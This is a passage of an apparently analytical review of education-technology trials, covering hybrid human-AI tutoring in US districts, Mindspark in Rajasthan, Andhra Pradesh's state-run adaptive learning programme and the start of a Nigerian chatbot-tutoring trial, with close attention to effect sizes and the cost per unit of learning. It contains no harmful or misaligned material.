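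In the first three districts, human tutoring had no detectable effect, so the hybrids had no benefit to preserve. They did no worse than human tutoring there, and may have done better in Chicago and Fulton. But none of their gains is clearly different from zero, though Fulton's comes closest (p = 0.07).

The Chicago study is the closest to a repeat of the Saga trial. Saga advised the district, which used its own tutors, and students again alternated between a tutor and software, but in groups of eight instead of four. The 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of 0.05 SD to a gain of 0.25 SD, which is compatible with both the original result and no effect.

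Greenville provides the clearest test of removing the tutor. Its three middle schools randomly assigned students to online tutoring in groups of three, to an adaptive maths program on their own, or to neither. Both programmes ran in the same homeroom period and gave students about ten hours over the year. Students offered a tutor gained 0.10 SD, while those offered only the software gained 0.03 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.10. Some control students also used the same software or a similar program, which would hide part of its effect. Even so, the result suggests that the tutor contributes more than the software to the gains from a hybrid programme.

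Bhatt and colleagues also report that over 80% of the schools' tutoring coordinators said more than three-quarters of their students already had software for maths or reading. This weakens the case for hybrids in particular, because a hybrid now gives many students more of something they already have. In their paper on Saga, the researchers warned that each extra hour on such programs may add less than the one before, and that a school already using a lot of software might gain nothing from more.

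### Fewer hours at about the same return

The initiative had looked much more successful the year before. K-12 Dive reported that students tutored in Chicago and Fulton County in 2022–23 gained two-thirds of a school year of maths. In 2023–24, the gain across eight systems and two subjects was one to two months of learning.

Students received far less tutoring than the 34 to 82 hours in the Saga trials. Most districts set lower targets than Saga's and still missed them. Chicago planned at least 100 sessions per student and delivered about 40. Greenville planned 60 and delivered 20. In Fulton, students who attended received between a fifth and a third of the intended time. Many sites were in their first year and started only in the spring. School staff also told the researchers that too many other things competed for time in the school day.

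Bhatt and colleagues argue that the tutoring remained about as effective per minute as Saga's. They plotted each site's gain against its minutes of tutoring, fitted a line through zero, and found a slope similar to Saga's. Students who attended standard tutoring gained 0.055 SD in 17 hours, or about 0.0032 SD per hour. At that rate, 82 hours would produce 0.26 SD, the average effect the report gives for Saga.

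The match is encouraging but weak evidence. Each line is fitted to at most eight sites, whose gains range from almost nothing to 0.16 SD, and a line forced through zero will slope upwards whenever the average gain is positive. If the Saga students received closer to 34 hours than 82, the return per hour has more than halved. Nobody randomly assigned the number of hours, so sites that delivered more hours may have had larger gains because they were better run.

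If the return per hour did hold, the problem was the cost of each hour. Standard tutoring cost about $2,000 per student for 17 hours, or $116 an hour. Saga's original programme cost $3,500, or $43 an hour if students received 82 hours and $103 if they received 34. Districts hire and train tutors before the year begins, so they can't recover much of a programme's cost when an assembly or a test displaces a session. At the same return per hour, providing 50 hours for the same $2,000 would cut the cost of a 0.1 SD gain from $3,600 to about $1,250. That would save more per unit of learning than switching to a hybrid did in the Saga trial, without requiring any software.

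The initiative is still enrolling students into 2026, and its researchers plan to publish results from all years, including which students benefit most from which version.

### Smaller effects in larger programmes

The same decline appears across the wider research on tutoring. Kraft and colleagues pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.42 SD. Among American programmes that used independent standardised tests, the gain was 0.21 SD in programmes for 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD in larger ones. Non-randomised studies of programmes with thousands of students often find even smaller gains.

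Researchers have tested several explanations for why tutoring programmes lose some of their effect as they grow. Larger programmes tend to have more students per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring, which fits what happened in the eight school systems. They may also take in students who benefit less, and recent studies suggest that the quality of delivery falls. The evidence that journals favour positive results is mixed. Programmes that combined the features researchers recommend lost less of their effect, but those features cost money, and districts usually expand tutoring on a fixed budget.

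Kraft and colleagues could not establish whether larger groups, fewer hours or online delivery reduce the effect of tutoring on their own, which is the question that matters most for hybrids. Their review also excludes programmes that teach without a person, so it covers the human tutoring that a hybrid would reduce but not the software that would replace it. Kraft told The Hechinger Report that he and other researchers need to "recalibrate" expectations that small programmes had raised.

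### AI that advises the tutor

Some developers keep the number of students per tutor the same and use AI to help the tutor teach better. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford University built Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what a tutor might say next in an online chat, such as a guiding question or a hint. The tutor can edit or ignore the suggestion. In 2024, Wang's team reported a randomised trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 students. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. The gain was 9 points among students of the lowest-rated tutors.

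The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, or less than a dollar per student for a tutor with 24 students. By itself, it improves tutoring but adds to the programme's costs, because each tutor is paid the same and teaches the same students. Eedi's supervised AI let each tutor handle more chats, but it cut the cost of a chat by only 13.6%.

Tutor CoPilot could save money if it let a provider hire less experienced tutors at lower pay without losing quality. This is plausible because weaker tutors gained more from the tool. Saga's cost breakdown above implies that a tutor costs about $32,000 a year, so hiring at 10% less would save $3,200 per tutor, or about $135 for each of 24 students. Nobody has tested whether quality would hold with lower-paid hires, since the trial gave the tool to existing tutors. The trial also measured mastery of single topics instead of scores on a broad test, so its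 result can't be converted into dollars per 0.1 SD.

The tool may be worth more to a fast-growing programme, where it could limit the loss of quality when the provider has to hire weaker tutors.

### More help for weaker students

Another way to reach more students with the same tutors is to ration the tutors' attention. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 635 students in grades five to eight at one middle school. The students practised maths on IXL, an adaptive program, throughout 2024–25. They had only the software in the autumn, and in the spring university students joined by video as tutors for two practice sessions a week of about 30 minutes each.

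Students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous state test got proactive help, in which a tutor with about four students visited each in turn for seven or eight minutes. Students at or above the median worked alone and could ask for help from one tutor shared among about ten. In a class of 20 split evenly, this takes three and a half tutors, 30% fewer than the five needed to give everyone proactive help. The paper describes the policy as cost-effective but gives no costs.

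Among the 287 students closest to the median, students spent 25% more time on the software when the tutors arrived and became proficient in 36% more skills. Their growth on MAP, the standardised test, rose from about 1.3 to about 1.9 times the national norm. For all students, the improvement was less than half as large and could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

The comparison is between autumn and spring, and no group went without tutors in the spring, so anything else that changed between the two terms could have contributed to the improvement. Between the winter and spring tests, average scores rose by 13 points in grade five, where the norm is 4, but by 3 points in grades six and seven, where the norms are 4 and 3. Two of the four grades therefore show no sign of the improvement, which is odd if tutors caused it.

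The evidence on rationing is also thin. Students just below the median, who got proactive help, did no better than students just above it, who had to ask. That suggests a programme could withdraw proactive help from students near the median without much loss, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction. Average growth was higher in the proactive group, and the benefit seemed larger for students further below the median, though that trend could also be due to chance.

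Gurung and colleagues describe two other studies that test hybrids on standardised exams. In their own year-long comparison, adding remote tutors to software made no overall difference to state test scores, although students one standard deviation below average gained an extra 0.15 SD. The other study, a trial of online tutoring combined with software, found an overall gain of only 0.05 SD, but 0.26 SD among students who put in the recommended time. Like Khan Academy's 0.26 SD, the larger figure excludes students who used the programme for less than the recommended time.

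## Mindspark from Delhi learning centres to Rajasthan public schools

Mindspark, an Indian adaptive program for maths and language, does not use human tutors, unlike the American hybrids. Economists have tested it under three staffing arrangements, each cheaper than the last: after-school centres in Delhi, school computer labs in Rajasthan with one supervisor each, and the same labs with supervisors shared between schools.

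### How the program places a student

Educational Initiatives, a company in Ahmedabad, launched Mindspark in 2009. According to Harvard Business School's *Mindspark* (2023), the program's questions get harder in small steps, and it selects them based on what a student already knows and which misconceptions the student's answers reveal.

A new student takes a diagnostic test that adjusts to their answers and estimates the grade level they have reached in each subject. Lessons begin at that level, whatever grade the student attends, and move up as the student progresses. Students retake the diagnostic every school year. Each question is labelled with its grade in the official curriculum, so researchers can see how far below their grade's textbook a child is working.

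*Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports that the average grade-eight student in Rajasthan was working at about grade-four level in maths and grade-six level in Hindi. Grade-eight students ranged from grade two to grade eight in maths, and 79% of that variation lay within classrooms. A teacher who follows the grade-eight textbook is therefore teaching material that most of the class is not ready for. Software that starts each child at their own level has more to offer in such a class than in one where students are at similar levels.

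### Four and a half months in Delhi

*Disrupting Education* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) tested Mindspark in after-school centres in Delhi. A lottery gave places to 314 of the students who had expressed interest. After four and a half months, they scored 0.37 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than those who lost the lottery.

These are the effects of winning a place, whether or not the student attended. The researchers estimate that attending for 90 days would raise scores by 0.6 SD in maths and 0.39 SD in Hindi, which implies that the average winner attended for a little over half that many days.

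The centres cost $180 per student a year, or about $68 for four and a half months. Even with the whole cost assigned to maths, that is $18 per 0.1 SD gained. This is excellent value, but $180 is nearly a third of the $565 that Rajasthan spent on each government-school student in 2018–19.

Other features of the trial would have been hard to reproduce in ordinary schools. The students had asked to take part, and the centres had staff dedicated to running Mindspark. Sessions were held outside the school day, so students missed no lessons. The centres also paid rent and often ran below capacity. IndiaSpend's *Tech, If Used Correctly, Could Transform Learning in India’s Govt Schools* reported the researchers' estimate that a large-scale version could cost as little as $2 per student a month, or $24 a year, but nobody had yet built one.

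### Fitting the software into the school day

Educational Initiatives and the Rajasthan government worked with the researchers to redesign the programme to run inside public schools. The company identified 80 schools in four districts with the infrastructure for a computer lab. The researchers paired schools of similar size and randomly chose one from each pair to get Mindspark. The 40 chosen schools had about 6,500 students in grades one to eight, more than 20 times as many as in the Delhi trial.

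All 80 schools were among Rajasthan's roughly 10,000 Adarsh schools, which teach grades 1 to 12 and are larger and better equipped than the state's stand-alone primary schools. The results therefore apply to a large group of schools but not to the poorest ones.

Each lab had laptops with extra batteries for power cuts. Every grade spent six of its 48 weekly periods in the lab, three on maths and three on Hindi. Those periods equalled about 25% of normal teaching time in the two subjects in grades one to five, and 40% to 50% in grades six to eight. When there were too few laptops, two students of the same sex and similar level shared one, each with their own headphones.

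A lab supervisor, hired locally for about $150 a month, kept the machines running and helped students log in, but did no teaching. The class's regular teacher was supposed to attend, answer questions and keep order.

Replacing lessons with software was risky. Muralidharan and Singh cite an earlier Indian trial in which it lowered scores and a large Brazilian programme in which replacing lessons with Khan Academy had no significant effect. The designers therefore tried to win teachers' support by presenting Mindspark as a complement to teaching, giving teachers a dashboard of each student's gaps, and having the supervisors handle the technical work. After two years, 99% of the maths and Hindi teachers interviewed called the program useful, but when observers visited the labs, the teacher was there only about half the time.

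### What students gained

The researchers wrote their own paper tests, using questions from outside Mindspark that ran from very basic skills up to grade level.

| Time since the start | Maths | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 months | 0.15 SD | 0.11 SD |
| 18 months | 0.22 SD | 0.20 SD |
| About 30 months, the last part with fewer supervisors | 0.24 SD | 0.21 SD |

These are the effects of assigning whole schools to Mindspark, so students did not select themselves into the programme. About 35% of the children who took the first test missed the 18-month test, but the share was almost the same in both groups.

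The gains were large compared with what students normally learned. In grades six to eight, students in the comparison schools improved by 0.25 SD in maths over the 18 months, and Mindspark added another 0.25 SD. Weak and strong students gained about equally in maths, but in Hindi the weakest fifth gained 0.28 SD and the strongest fifth about 0.08 SD.

### Replacing lessons or adding time

Part of the gain could come from extra time on maths and Hindi. In grades six to eight, comparison schools taught about 6.3 periods of maths a week, while Mindspark schools taught 4.8 in the classroom and three in the lab, about 25% more in total. Hindi followed the same pattern. Roughly half of the lab time therefore came from other subjects, and English, science, social studies and Sanskrit each lost between a quarter and two-thirds of a period a week. In the primary grades, total time on maths and Hindi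 rose by only about 6.5%, which could be due to chance.

Two comparisons suggest that the extra time explains little of the effect. In grades six to eight, students in the Mindspark schools had 25% more time but learned 64% more in Hindi and 100% more in maths than students in the comparison schools. In the grades where total time in the subject had not increased, which covered about a quarter of the students tested, the gains were 0.21 SD in maths and 0.18 SD in Hindi, nearly the same as in the full sample. Head teachers chose the timetables, so the schools in this second comparison may differ from the others in ways it misses.

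Mindspark probably succeeded where other replacements failed because many students were learning very little from the lessons it replaced. Students would lose more from the same swap in a school where they can follow the textbook.

### No gain on school exams

Students in Mindspark schools did no better on the official exams in grades five and eight. In maths, 35% of grade-eight students earned a B or better, and the programme's estimated effect was a fall of 4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Other subjects showed no significant change.

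The program's records suggest a possible explanation. More than 97% of the 3.6 million maths questions that grade-eight students saw in the second year came from lower grades. The share was about 80% for grade-five maths and about 65% for Hindi in both grades. A 13-year-old who learns fractions for the first time has learned something valuable but still can't answer a grade-eight algebra question. The schools had also given up some lessons that prepared students for the exam.

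The Delhi trial fits this explanation. It found no overall effect on school maths exams but small gains in Hindi, where students were closer to grade level. Students in the top third of starting scores, whose lessons were closest to the textbook, improved on their exams.

Some of the exams may also be too lenient to detect learning. Grade-eight students averaged 89 out of 100 on their half-year maths exam, although the diagnostic placed them four grades behind. But the end-of-year exam, which spread students out more, also showed no gain.

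The lack of exam gains affects whether a government will pay for Mindspark, because a ministry that judged it by exam results would see no return on the extra spending. It also affects whether teachers will make time for the programme. De Barros and Ganimian (2023) write that individualised teaching works when teachers carry it out, but that teachers have often been reluctant to add it to regular lessons, presumably because they are under pressure to finish the curriculum and prepare students for exams. The Rajasthan trial left out grades nine and ten partly because those grades have high-stakes exams.

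### Was it twice as cost-effective as Delhi?

Muralidharan and Singh conclude that the school version bought twice as much learning per dollar as the Delhi centres. Their comparison covers the first four to five months of each:

| | Delhi centres | Rajasthan schools |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost per student | $180 | $41 |
| Cost of 4.5 months at that rate | $68 | $15 |
| Gain in maths | 0.37 SD | 0.15 SD |
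| Gain in Hindi | 0.23 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Cost per 0.1 SD in maths | $18 | $10 |
| Cost per 0.1 SD in Hindi | $29 | $14 |

When Mindspark moved from Delhi learning centres to Rajasthan public schools, its cost fell by more than three-quarters and the learning gain fell by a little over half. The school version used its computers for more of the day, paid no rent and relied on teachers the state already employed.

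The result depends on counting only 4.5 months of Rajasthan's first-year cost. Students began using Mindspark in about November 2017, and much of the first year's money may have paid for only the few months of use that followed. If the full $41 paid for only those months, the cost was $27 per 0.1 SD in maths, which is more than in Delhi.

The Rajasthan programme cost about $78 per student over 18 months. Splitting that equally between the subjects gives about $18 per 0.1 SD in maths and $20 in Hindi, including laptops. Khan Academy's figure of about $4 in Uttar Pradesh excludes the tablets. There is no comparable figure for Delhi because that trial ended after 4.5 months, and gains from short programmes tend to fade. The school model is clearly affordable on a scale that the centres were not, but the evidence that it is also twice as efficient is weak.

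Mindspark did not save Rajasthan any money. It replaced lessons but not teachers, so its second-year cost of $37 per student raised spending by about 6.5%.

### Fewer supervisors

Lab staff were the largest recurring expense after the laptops, and the government and the programme's funders wanted to reduce it. In July 2019, at the start of the third year, the programme stopped placing a supervisor in every school and had each supervisor rotate among three or four schools.

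Use of Mindspark fell to about half of the previous year's level. Educational Initiatives saw the drop in its usage records and worked with the schools to fix the problems, and by November use was back to where it had been a year earlier. Over the whole year, use was about 15% lower than the year before.

| | Second year, one supervisor per school | Third year, one per 3–4 schools |
|---|---|---|
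| Annual cost per student | $37 | $25 |
| Hours of use per student, both subjects | 59 | 51 |
| Gain during the year, maths | 0.14 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Gain during the year, Hindi | 0.12 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Cost per 0.1 SD, all charged to maths | $26 | $25 |
| Cost per 0.1 SD, all charged to Hindi | $31 | $36 |
| Cost per 0.1 SD, both gains added together | $14 | $15 |

The cost fell by 32%, so the learning gains had to be at least 68% as large as before for the programme to stay as cost-effective. They were 71% as large in maths and 58% as large in Hindi, and the overall cost per unit of learning was almost the same.

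The researchers estimated the yearly gains by comparing students who had the same score a year earlier, some in Mindspark schools and some not, because the two groups of schools had already diverged by the third year. These estimates are therefore not experimental results, and they are valid only if the previous year's score captures everything relevant about a student's past. For the first time, the third-year tests also included absent students whom the researchers visited at home.

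The decline could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the third-year maths gain runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the cost per 0.1 SD could be anywhere from $13 to more than $200. The third-year Hindi gain is not clearly different from zero.

Cutting supervisors also doesn't explain the whole saving. At $150 a month each, going from 40 supervisors to about 11 saves roughly $8 per student a year, but the cost fell by $12. The rest probably came from training and support that schools no longer needed once the programme was established. If so, the programme would have cost about $33 per student in the third year with a supervisor in every school. Dividing that by the second-year gains gives about $13 per 0.1 SD with both subjects added together, slightly better than the $15 with fewer supervisors. On these figures, the cut made the programme slightly less cost-effective, though the uncertainty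 is much larger than the difference.

Muralidharan and Singh attribute the smaller gains to lower use, because each hour on Mindspark seemed to raise scores as much as before. Ten hours of use was associated with a gain of about 0.07 SD in maths in both years, and in Hindi with 0.06 SD in the second year and 0.08 SD in the third. But the average student's maths use fell by only about two hours, which at that rate explains less than half of the drop in maths gains from 0.14 to 0.10 SD. Hindi use fell by five hours, which explains more of the drop in Hindi gains. Students may also have concentrated less with fewer adults present, or the rest of the drop may be noise.

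### Why the gains levelled off

The total effect barely rose in the third year, from 0.22 to 0.24 SD in maths, although students were still gaining 0.10 SD a year. Earlier gains fade, and the researchers estimate that 60% to 70% of an effect survives to the next year:

*effect this year = share that survives × effect last year + gain this year*

With 65% of the earlier gain surviving, the formula gives 0.65 × 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.24 SD, matching the test results. If nothing changed, the maths effect would level off at about 0.29 SD with shared supervisors (0.10 ÷ 0.35) and at 0.40 SD with the second-year gains. A school would have to keep paying every year to hold students at either level. The effect after the software is removed is unknown, because the pandemic closed schools for about 18 months soon after the final test and the researchers dropped their plans for a longer follow-up.

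### What the price assumes

The $25 includes about $11 for laptops and fitting out the labs, $2 for the licence and $12 for staff, training and support, and each of these figures depends on an assumption.

- **Hardware.** The costing spreads about $354,000 of equipment and repairs over five years. If the laptops lasted three years, the third-year cost would be about $32.
- **The licence.** Educational Initiatives waived its fee for the study. The $2 is the maximum it has promised to charge for large government programmes, including cloud storage. At the $15 that a Khanmigo licence cost in Tennessee, the total would be $38.
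- **School size.** The trial schools averaged about 160 students in grades one to eight. A lab and a supervisor cost much the same for 80 students as for 160, so small schools would pay far more per student.

A state that already owns computer labs would pay less. Muralidharan and Singh put the third-year cost without hardware at about $11, which appears to leave out the licence as well. They regard this as the relevant figure for the many Indian schools that have computers but little software, since computers alone typically don't raise test scores.

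### From 40 schools to more than 2,000

By 2024–25 Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools in 13 Indian states, with more than 266,000 students. Recent versions use the equivalent of one supervisor for every eight schools, at most half the third-year staffing level. Muralidharan and Singh report no test results for these schools. They propose tracking hours of use instead, as a low-cost early sign of whether students are learning.

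Hours of use are worth tracking, since the third-year fall appeared in the usage records months before any test. But the records only helped because someone at the company read them and contacted the schools, and that work has to grow with the number of schools. Use can be low even when the programme runs well. A full timetable provides three and a half to four lab hours a week, so the 59 hours that the average student logged in the second year amount to about 16 weeks of lab periods. Global Innovation Fund's *Educational Initiatives*, an account by the programme's funder, puts use at about an hour a day, which is more than the timetable allowed.

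The fund required Educational Initiatives to make its methods public as a condition of funding, and the company produced a handbook and a toolkit for other providers. Khan Academy in Uttar Pradesh and the state programme in Andhra Pradesh, which uses software from Educational Initiatives' competitor ConveGenius, have since drawn on the company's in-school model.

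## Andhra Pradesh's state-run adaptive learning programme

Funders and a waived licence fee covered much of the cost of the Mindspark trials. In the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the education department runs a similar programme with public money. PAL Works's *Personalised Adaptive Learning (PAL)* (2026), a brochure from a group that promotes such software, calls it India's only fully state-funded programme of this kind. "State" here means government in general, because the central government agreed to pay 60% and Andhra Pradesh 40%, according to the Government of Andhra Pradesh's *Implementing Personalised Adaptive Learning in Schools* (2019).

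### Two maths lessons a week

*Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India* (Cupito, 2025) describes the programme as it began in 2019. The state gave 520 schools 30 tablets each, loaded with maths software, and told them to set up a lab. Maths teachers take grades six to nine to the lab for two of their eight weekly 40-minute maths periods. The software comes from ConveGenius, one of the companies that met the state's quality criteria in a 2019 pilot.

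At the start of each chapter, the program tests what the student already knows and then sets videos and questions to fill the gaps. The chapters follow the state curriculum, so a student works on the textbook's topics even when the exercises come from a lower grade. Students get no extra maths time, because the lab periods replace ordinary lessons.

### The 2023–2025 evaluation

Michael Kremer led the evaluation at the University of Chicago's Development Innovation Lab. The study covered 14,000 students in 120 schools, 60 with the programme and 60 without. The researchers tested students on maths from grade two up to their own grade, using an assessment designed independently of the software.

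PAL Works reports that over 17 months, students in the programme's schools improved by 0.74 SD and those in the comparison schools by 0.31 SD. The difference of 0.43 SD is well above the 0.25 SD the study was designed to detect, and nearly twice the 0.22 SD that Muralidharan and Singh found for Mindspark in maths after 18 months in Rajasthan.

Press accounts mostly give the result as a multiple, usually that students learned about 2.3 times as fast. The ratio of the two SD figures is 2.4. The SD gain is better for comparing programmes, because a multiple depends heavily on how little the comparison group learned. Mindspark doubled the rate of learning in grades six to eight in Rajasthan with a gain of only 0.25 SD, because students there were also learning slowly without it.

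EducationWorld reports gains of 2.31 years of schooling for girls and 1.54 for boys. These seem to be in addition to normal progress, since 0.43 SD is about two years' learning at the comparison schools' pace. Girls used the software more, which may explain part of their lead. Grade-six students gained 2.04 years in one school year, while grades seven to nine gained between 1.54 and 2.36 years over two years. The weakest students improved most, according to Vision IAS's *If I were a policymaker in India, I’d go ahead with personalised* (2025), a summary of an interview with Kremer.

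The average student used the software for 35.3 hours, according to Unacademy's *Personalised software doubled learning rates in Andhra govt schools*, which equals about 26 weeks of full attendance at two 40-minute sessions a week. If holidays took up a quarter of the 17 months, students received roughly half the scheduled time. Each hour of use raised learning by about 0.012 SD, between the rates for Mindspark in Rajasthan (0.007 SD) and Khan Academy in Uttar Pradesh (0.019 SD).

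### How far to trust the 0.43

The size of the gain is plausible, but four features of the trial could have inflated it.

The students took the test on tablets. Those in the programme had used tablets every week, while many in the comparison schools had not, so familiarity with the device could explain some of the difference. The researchers tested this possibility in a follow-up.

The description of how schools entered the trial is also confusing. The evaluators' updated entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their trials, describes assigning 120 schools to have the programme or not. But it also describes drawing the 60 programme schools from the 500 or more already using the software, with each school's chance of selection depending on its past use. If so, those schools might differ from the others in more than the software. Other details suggest a cleaner design,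 in which the 60 schools were new to the software. The entry refers separately to 500 "non-RCT" schools that had the programme before the trial, and the state counted 560 schools that year, which fits 500 old ones and 60 new.

Cupito registered the trial in January 2025, about 18 months after it began, so the registration can't show that the researchers chose their main measure in advance. A maths test is the obvious choice for a maths program, though. The researchers also listed the state's own school assessments as a source of results. The 0.43 figure comes from the independent test, and in Rajasthan Mindspark raised scores on such a test without raising exam marks.

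Finally, the trial began about four years after the labs opened, just as the state was paying the programme unusual attention. In *Making technology in schools effective*, S. Suresh Kumar, then the state's commissioner of school education, writes that use rose fivefold in a year. He credits weekly use targets for every student, dashboards for schools and districts, a senior official responsible for the programme, and weekly reviews that praised the schools with the highest use. The 0.43 result therefore reflects the programme with the education department pushing hard, and the earlier version, with a fifth of the use, would presumably have achieved much less.

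### What $20 to $25 covers

Vision IAS's *Personalised Adaptive Learning in A.P. led to better math learning outcomes* (2025), a summary of a report in The Hindu, puts the cost at $20 to $25 per student a year but gives no breakdown. The registry entry contains no cost figure. The total could exclude the tablets, which the state bought with money from a national school fund, or it could include both the tablets and the teachers' time.

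The government's 2019 account gives enough prices for a rough check of the costs. The state obtained ₹300,000 per school for the tablet version, about $4,300 at the time, which also had to cover the software. It paid the software company ₹30,000 per school. Hardware makes up about 80% of the cost of such programmes, or ₹240,000 here, which leaves ₹30,000 for everything else. Enrolment figures from 2024 to 2026 imply about 265 students per school.

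| | Per school, per year | Per student, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets and lab, spread over five years | $690 | $2.60 |
| Software, if the state pays the fee every year | $430 | $1.60 |
| Field staff, training and the rest, if spent every year | $430 | $1.60 |
| Total | $1,550 | $5.80 |

The last row is tight but feasible. A field worker who covers 12 schools and earns $300 a month, twice what Rajasthan's lab supervisors earned, would cost $300 per school a year.

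The rebuilt total is about a quarter of the reported figure, even with the tablets included. It uses 2019 prices, which probably understate what the state pays now. But plausible changes to the hardware still leave the total below the reported figure. It comes to about $10 if the tablets last two years instead of five, or if a computer lab replaces them at the ₹640,000 per school that national policy allows.

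Two other accounting choices give figures closer to $20. Charging the whole tablet purchase to the first year gives about $16. Counting the teacher's time gives about $17, if a teacher earning $6,000 spends two of 30 weekly periods in the lab with a class of 35. The state would have paid the teacher for an ordinary lesson anyway, so this time is part of the full cost but not the incremental cost.

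The reported figure is therefore high enough to include devices, field staff and replacements. If it leaves out the devices, adding them would raise it to between $23 and $32.

At $20 to $25 a year, two school years of the programme cost $40 to $50, or about $9 to $12 per 0.1 SD. The cost per 0.1 SD rises to $15 at $32 a year and falls below $3 at the rebuilt estimate of $5.80. Even $15 is less than the roughly $18 per 0.1 SD that Mindspark cost in maths over its first 18 months. Khan Academy's $4 in Uttar Pradesh excludes the tablets, so it compares best with the lower estimates. The ranking could change if the tablet-based test overstated the programme's gain, since halving the gain would double its cost per 0.1 SD.

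None of this saves the state money. The teacher comes to the lab with the class, and the state hasn't used the software to employ fewer teachers. It filled 16,347 teaching posts in 2025, according to The Week's *Inside PAL system the tech revolutionising Andhra Pradesh government schools* (2026).

### From 56 schools to 1,500

The state planned to expand the programme much faster. In May 2019 the Financial Express reported that the software was going into more than 2,600 schools. It reached 520 that year, about 560 by 2023–24 and 1,224 by September 2025. By January 2026 The Week counted 1,502 schools with 381,000 students, about 11% of the state's government-school pupils.

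Central Square Foundation (2026), a non-profit that advised the state, published the government's account of its procurement in August 2026. The account was written in July 2019, so it covers the pilot and the plan for 2,600 schools but not the recent expansion. It is still the most detailed description of what a government has to arrange before ordinary schools can use software like this.

**Buying the software.** Indian states usually buy hardware and software in one tender, and because hardware makes up most of the price, bidders have a reason to include the cheapest software. Andhra Pradesh bought the two separately. Three companies (Educational Initiatives, which makes Mindspark, Funtoot and ConveGenius) ran their software unpaid in 56 schools for about seven weeks in early 2019, using their own field staff. All three qualified, and the state promised each at least 300 schools at the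 same price of ₹30,000, so that no company could win by cutting quality to lower its price.

**Buying everything else.** A single contractor, the "system integrator", would then supply the devices, hire the field staff and pay the software companies, so the state could hold one firm responsible. Bidders had to pass a technical round in which field support counted for about 60% of the marks and hardware for only 10%. The lowest bid that passed would win. In its account, the government concedes the weakness of this arrangement, that a contractor who wins on price may save money on field staff.

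The account recommends that the government pay interest on late payments and that the contractor pay penalties for late deliveries. It also advises states to apply for funds a year ahead. Choosing a contractor takes three to four months. Small companies may avoid government work because margins are thin and payment is uncertain.

Tablets for the pilot took 15 to 20 days to reach a central depot and were then delayed further, and some head teachers went to collect their own. A lab of 30 tablets can serve a whole class only if it has 30 students or fewer. Kumar writes that larger classes had to split into batches with separate timetables, which leaves the teacher responsible for students both inside and outside the lab. The state had considered moving tablets from small schools to large ones, or having two students share a tablet.

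Recent spending has also gone to devices. EducationWorld reports that the state plans to use Chromebooks, which last longer than tablets, as it expands the programme. NewsMeter's *Samagra Shiksha* (2025) reports that the central government approved ₹1.67 billion, about $19 million, for school computer labs in the state. In February 2026 The Tribune's *Questions over Chromebook procurement in Andhra Pradesh* carried allegations that the terms of a tender for 51,885 school Chromebooks favoured certain bidders. The NewsMeter and Tribune articles don't link this money to the adaptive software, but if the programme's labs use those machines, another budget covers part of its cost. J-PAL's *Scaling the Personalized Adaptive Learning Program in Andhra Pradesh, India* describes the approach as potentially cost-effective where governments have already invested in educational technology, which is a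 narrower claim than saying the programme justifies buying that technology.

In the pilot, one field worker supported teachers in four schools and was able to visit each school at least twice a week. Use of the software rose from 15% of the weekly target in the first week to 70% in the seventh. The state planned to assign each worker six schools after six months and perhaps ten after a year. Each worker now covers 10 to 15 schools, according to the AEA RCT Registry, and works for the software provider instead of a separate contractor.

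Teachers needed more than technical help. In a survey, 94% said they understood the software, but interviews suggested that most saw it as a way to revise after finishing the syllabus. Many also thought it helped strong students more than weak ones, although it is meant mainly for weaker students. Some worried that lab periods took time from the syllabus, and the state planned to cut it by 30%, partly in response. The pilot had avoided this conflict by running at the end of the school year, when most teachers had finished teaching the material.

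### Follow-up studies to March 2027

The researchers have registered further work that runs until March 2027. In the first part, they return to 40 programme schools and 40 comparison schools from the original trial to see whether the gains last. They test some students on paper and others on a tablet, which will show how much of the 0.43 SD gain came from students being used to the device. They also compare questions in English with questions in Telugu, the state's main language.

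The team is also testing students in 80 schools outside the trial, 40 residential and 40 from the group that had the software before 2023. The researchers accept that this comparison can't establish cause, because the schools weren't randomly assigned. They want to know whether hours of use predict test scores well enough to be used in their place. In the original trial the relationship was close to linear. If that holds elsewhere, the state could monitor 1,500 schools from usage records without testing everyone, as Muralidharan and Singh propose for Mindspark.

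A second study randomly assigns about 5,000 students to one of two versions of the software, without telling them or their teachers. When a student gets stuck, one version can go back to material from three or four grades earlier, while the other goes back at most one grade. In early results, students using the version that goes further back score about 1 percentage point, or 0.2 SD, higher on the program's own assessments, which may reward the extra practice more than an outside test would.

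The third study bears most directly on cost. The researchers randomly varied how often field workers visit 524 schools, within each worker's group of schools, and will measure the effect on use of the software. The software provider is responsible for the visits and also supplies both the visit log and the usage data. The study doesn't include a test of learning.

Its result should still be useful, because Rajasthan's cut in lab supervisors was not randomised. Doubling the number of field workers in Andhra Pradesh would add about $1.10 per student a year, at the $300 monthly wage assumed above. If learning rises in proportion to use, the extra workers would need to raise use by about 5% to pay for themselves on the programme's reported cost, or about 20% on the rebuilt cost.

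## AI tutoring trials in Nigeria and Ghana

The Indian programmes rely on exercises that a company wrote in advance. In 2024 a World Bank team tried a free chatbot that needed no question bank. The team estimated that each dollar spent returned $161 to $260 in future earnings, compared with the Chicago researchers' estimate of about $2 for high-dosage human tutoring.

### Six weeks with Copilot

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Benin City, Edo State, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students at nine public schools, aged about 15, could sign up for after-school English sessions, and about half did. A lottery gave places to 657 of them and left 671 in a control group that got no extra lessons.

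The schools ran twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, with about 30 students in a computer lab, two to a computer. The teacher gave each pair an opening prompt on a topic from the English curriculum, which instructed Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, to act as a tutor and not simply supply answers. The pairs chatted freely with Copilot while the teacher walked round and kept them on task.

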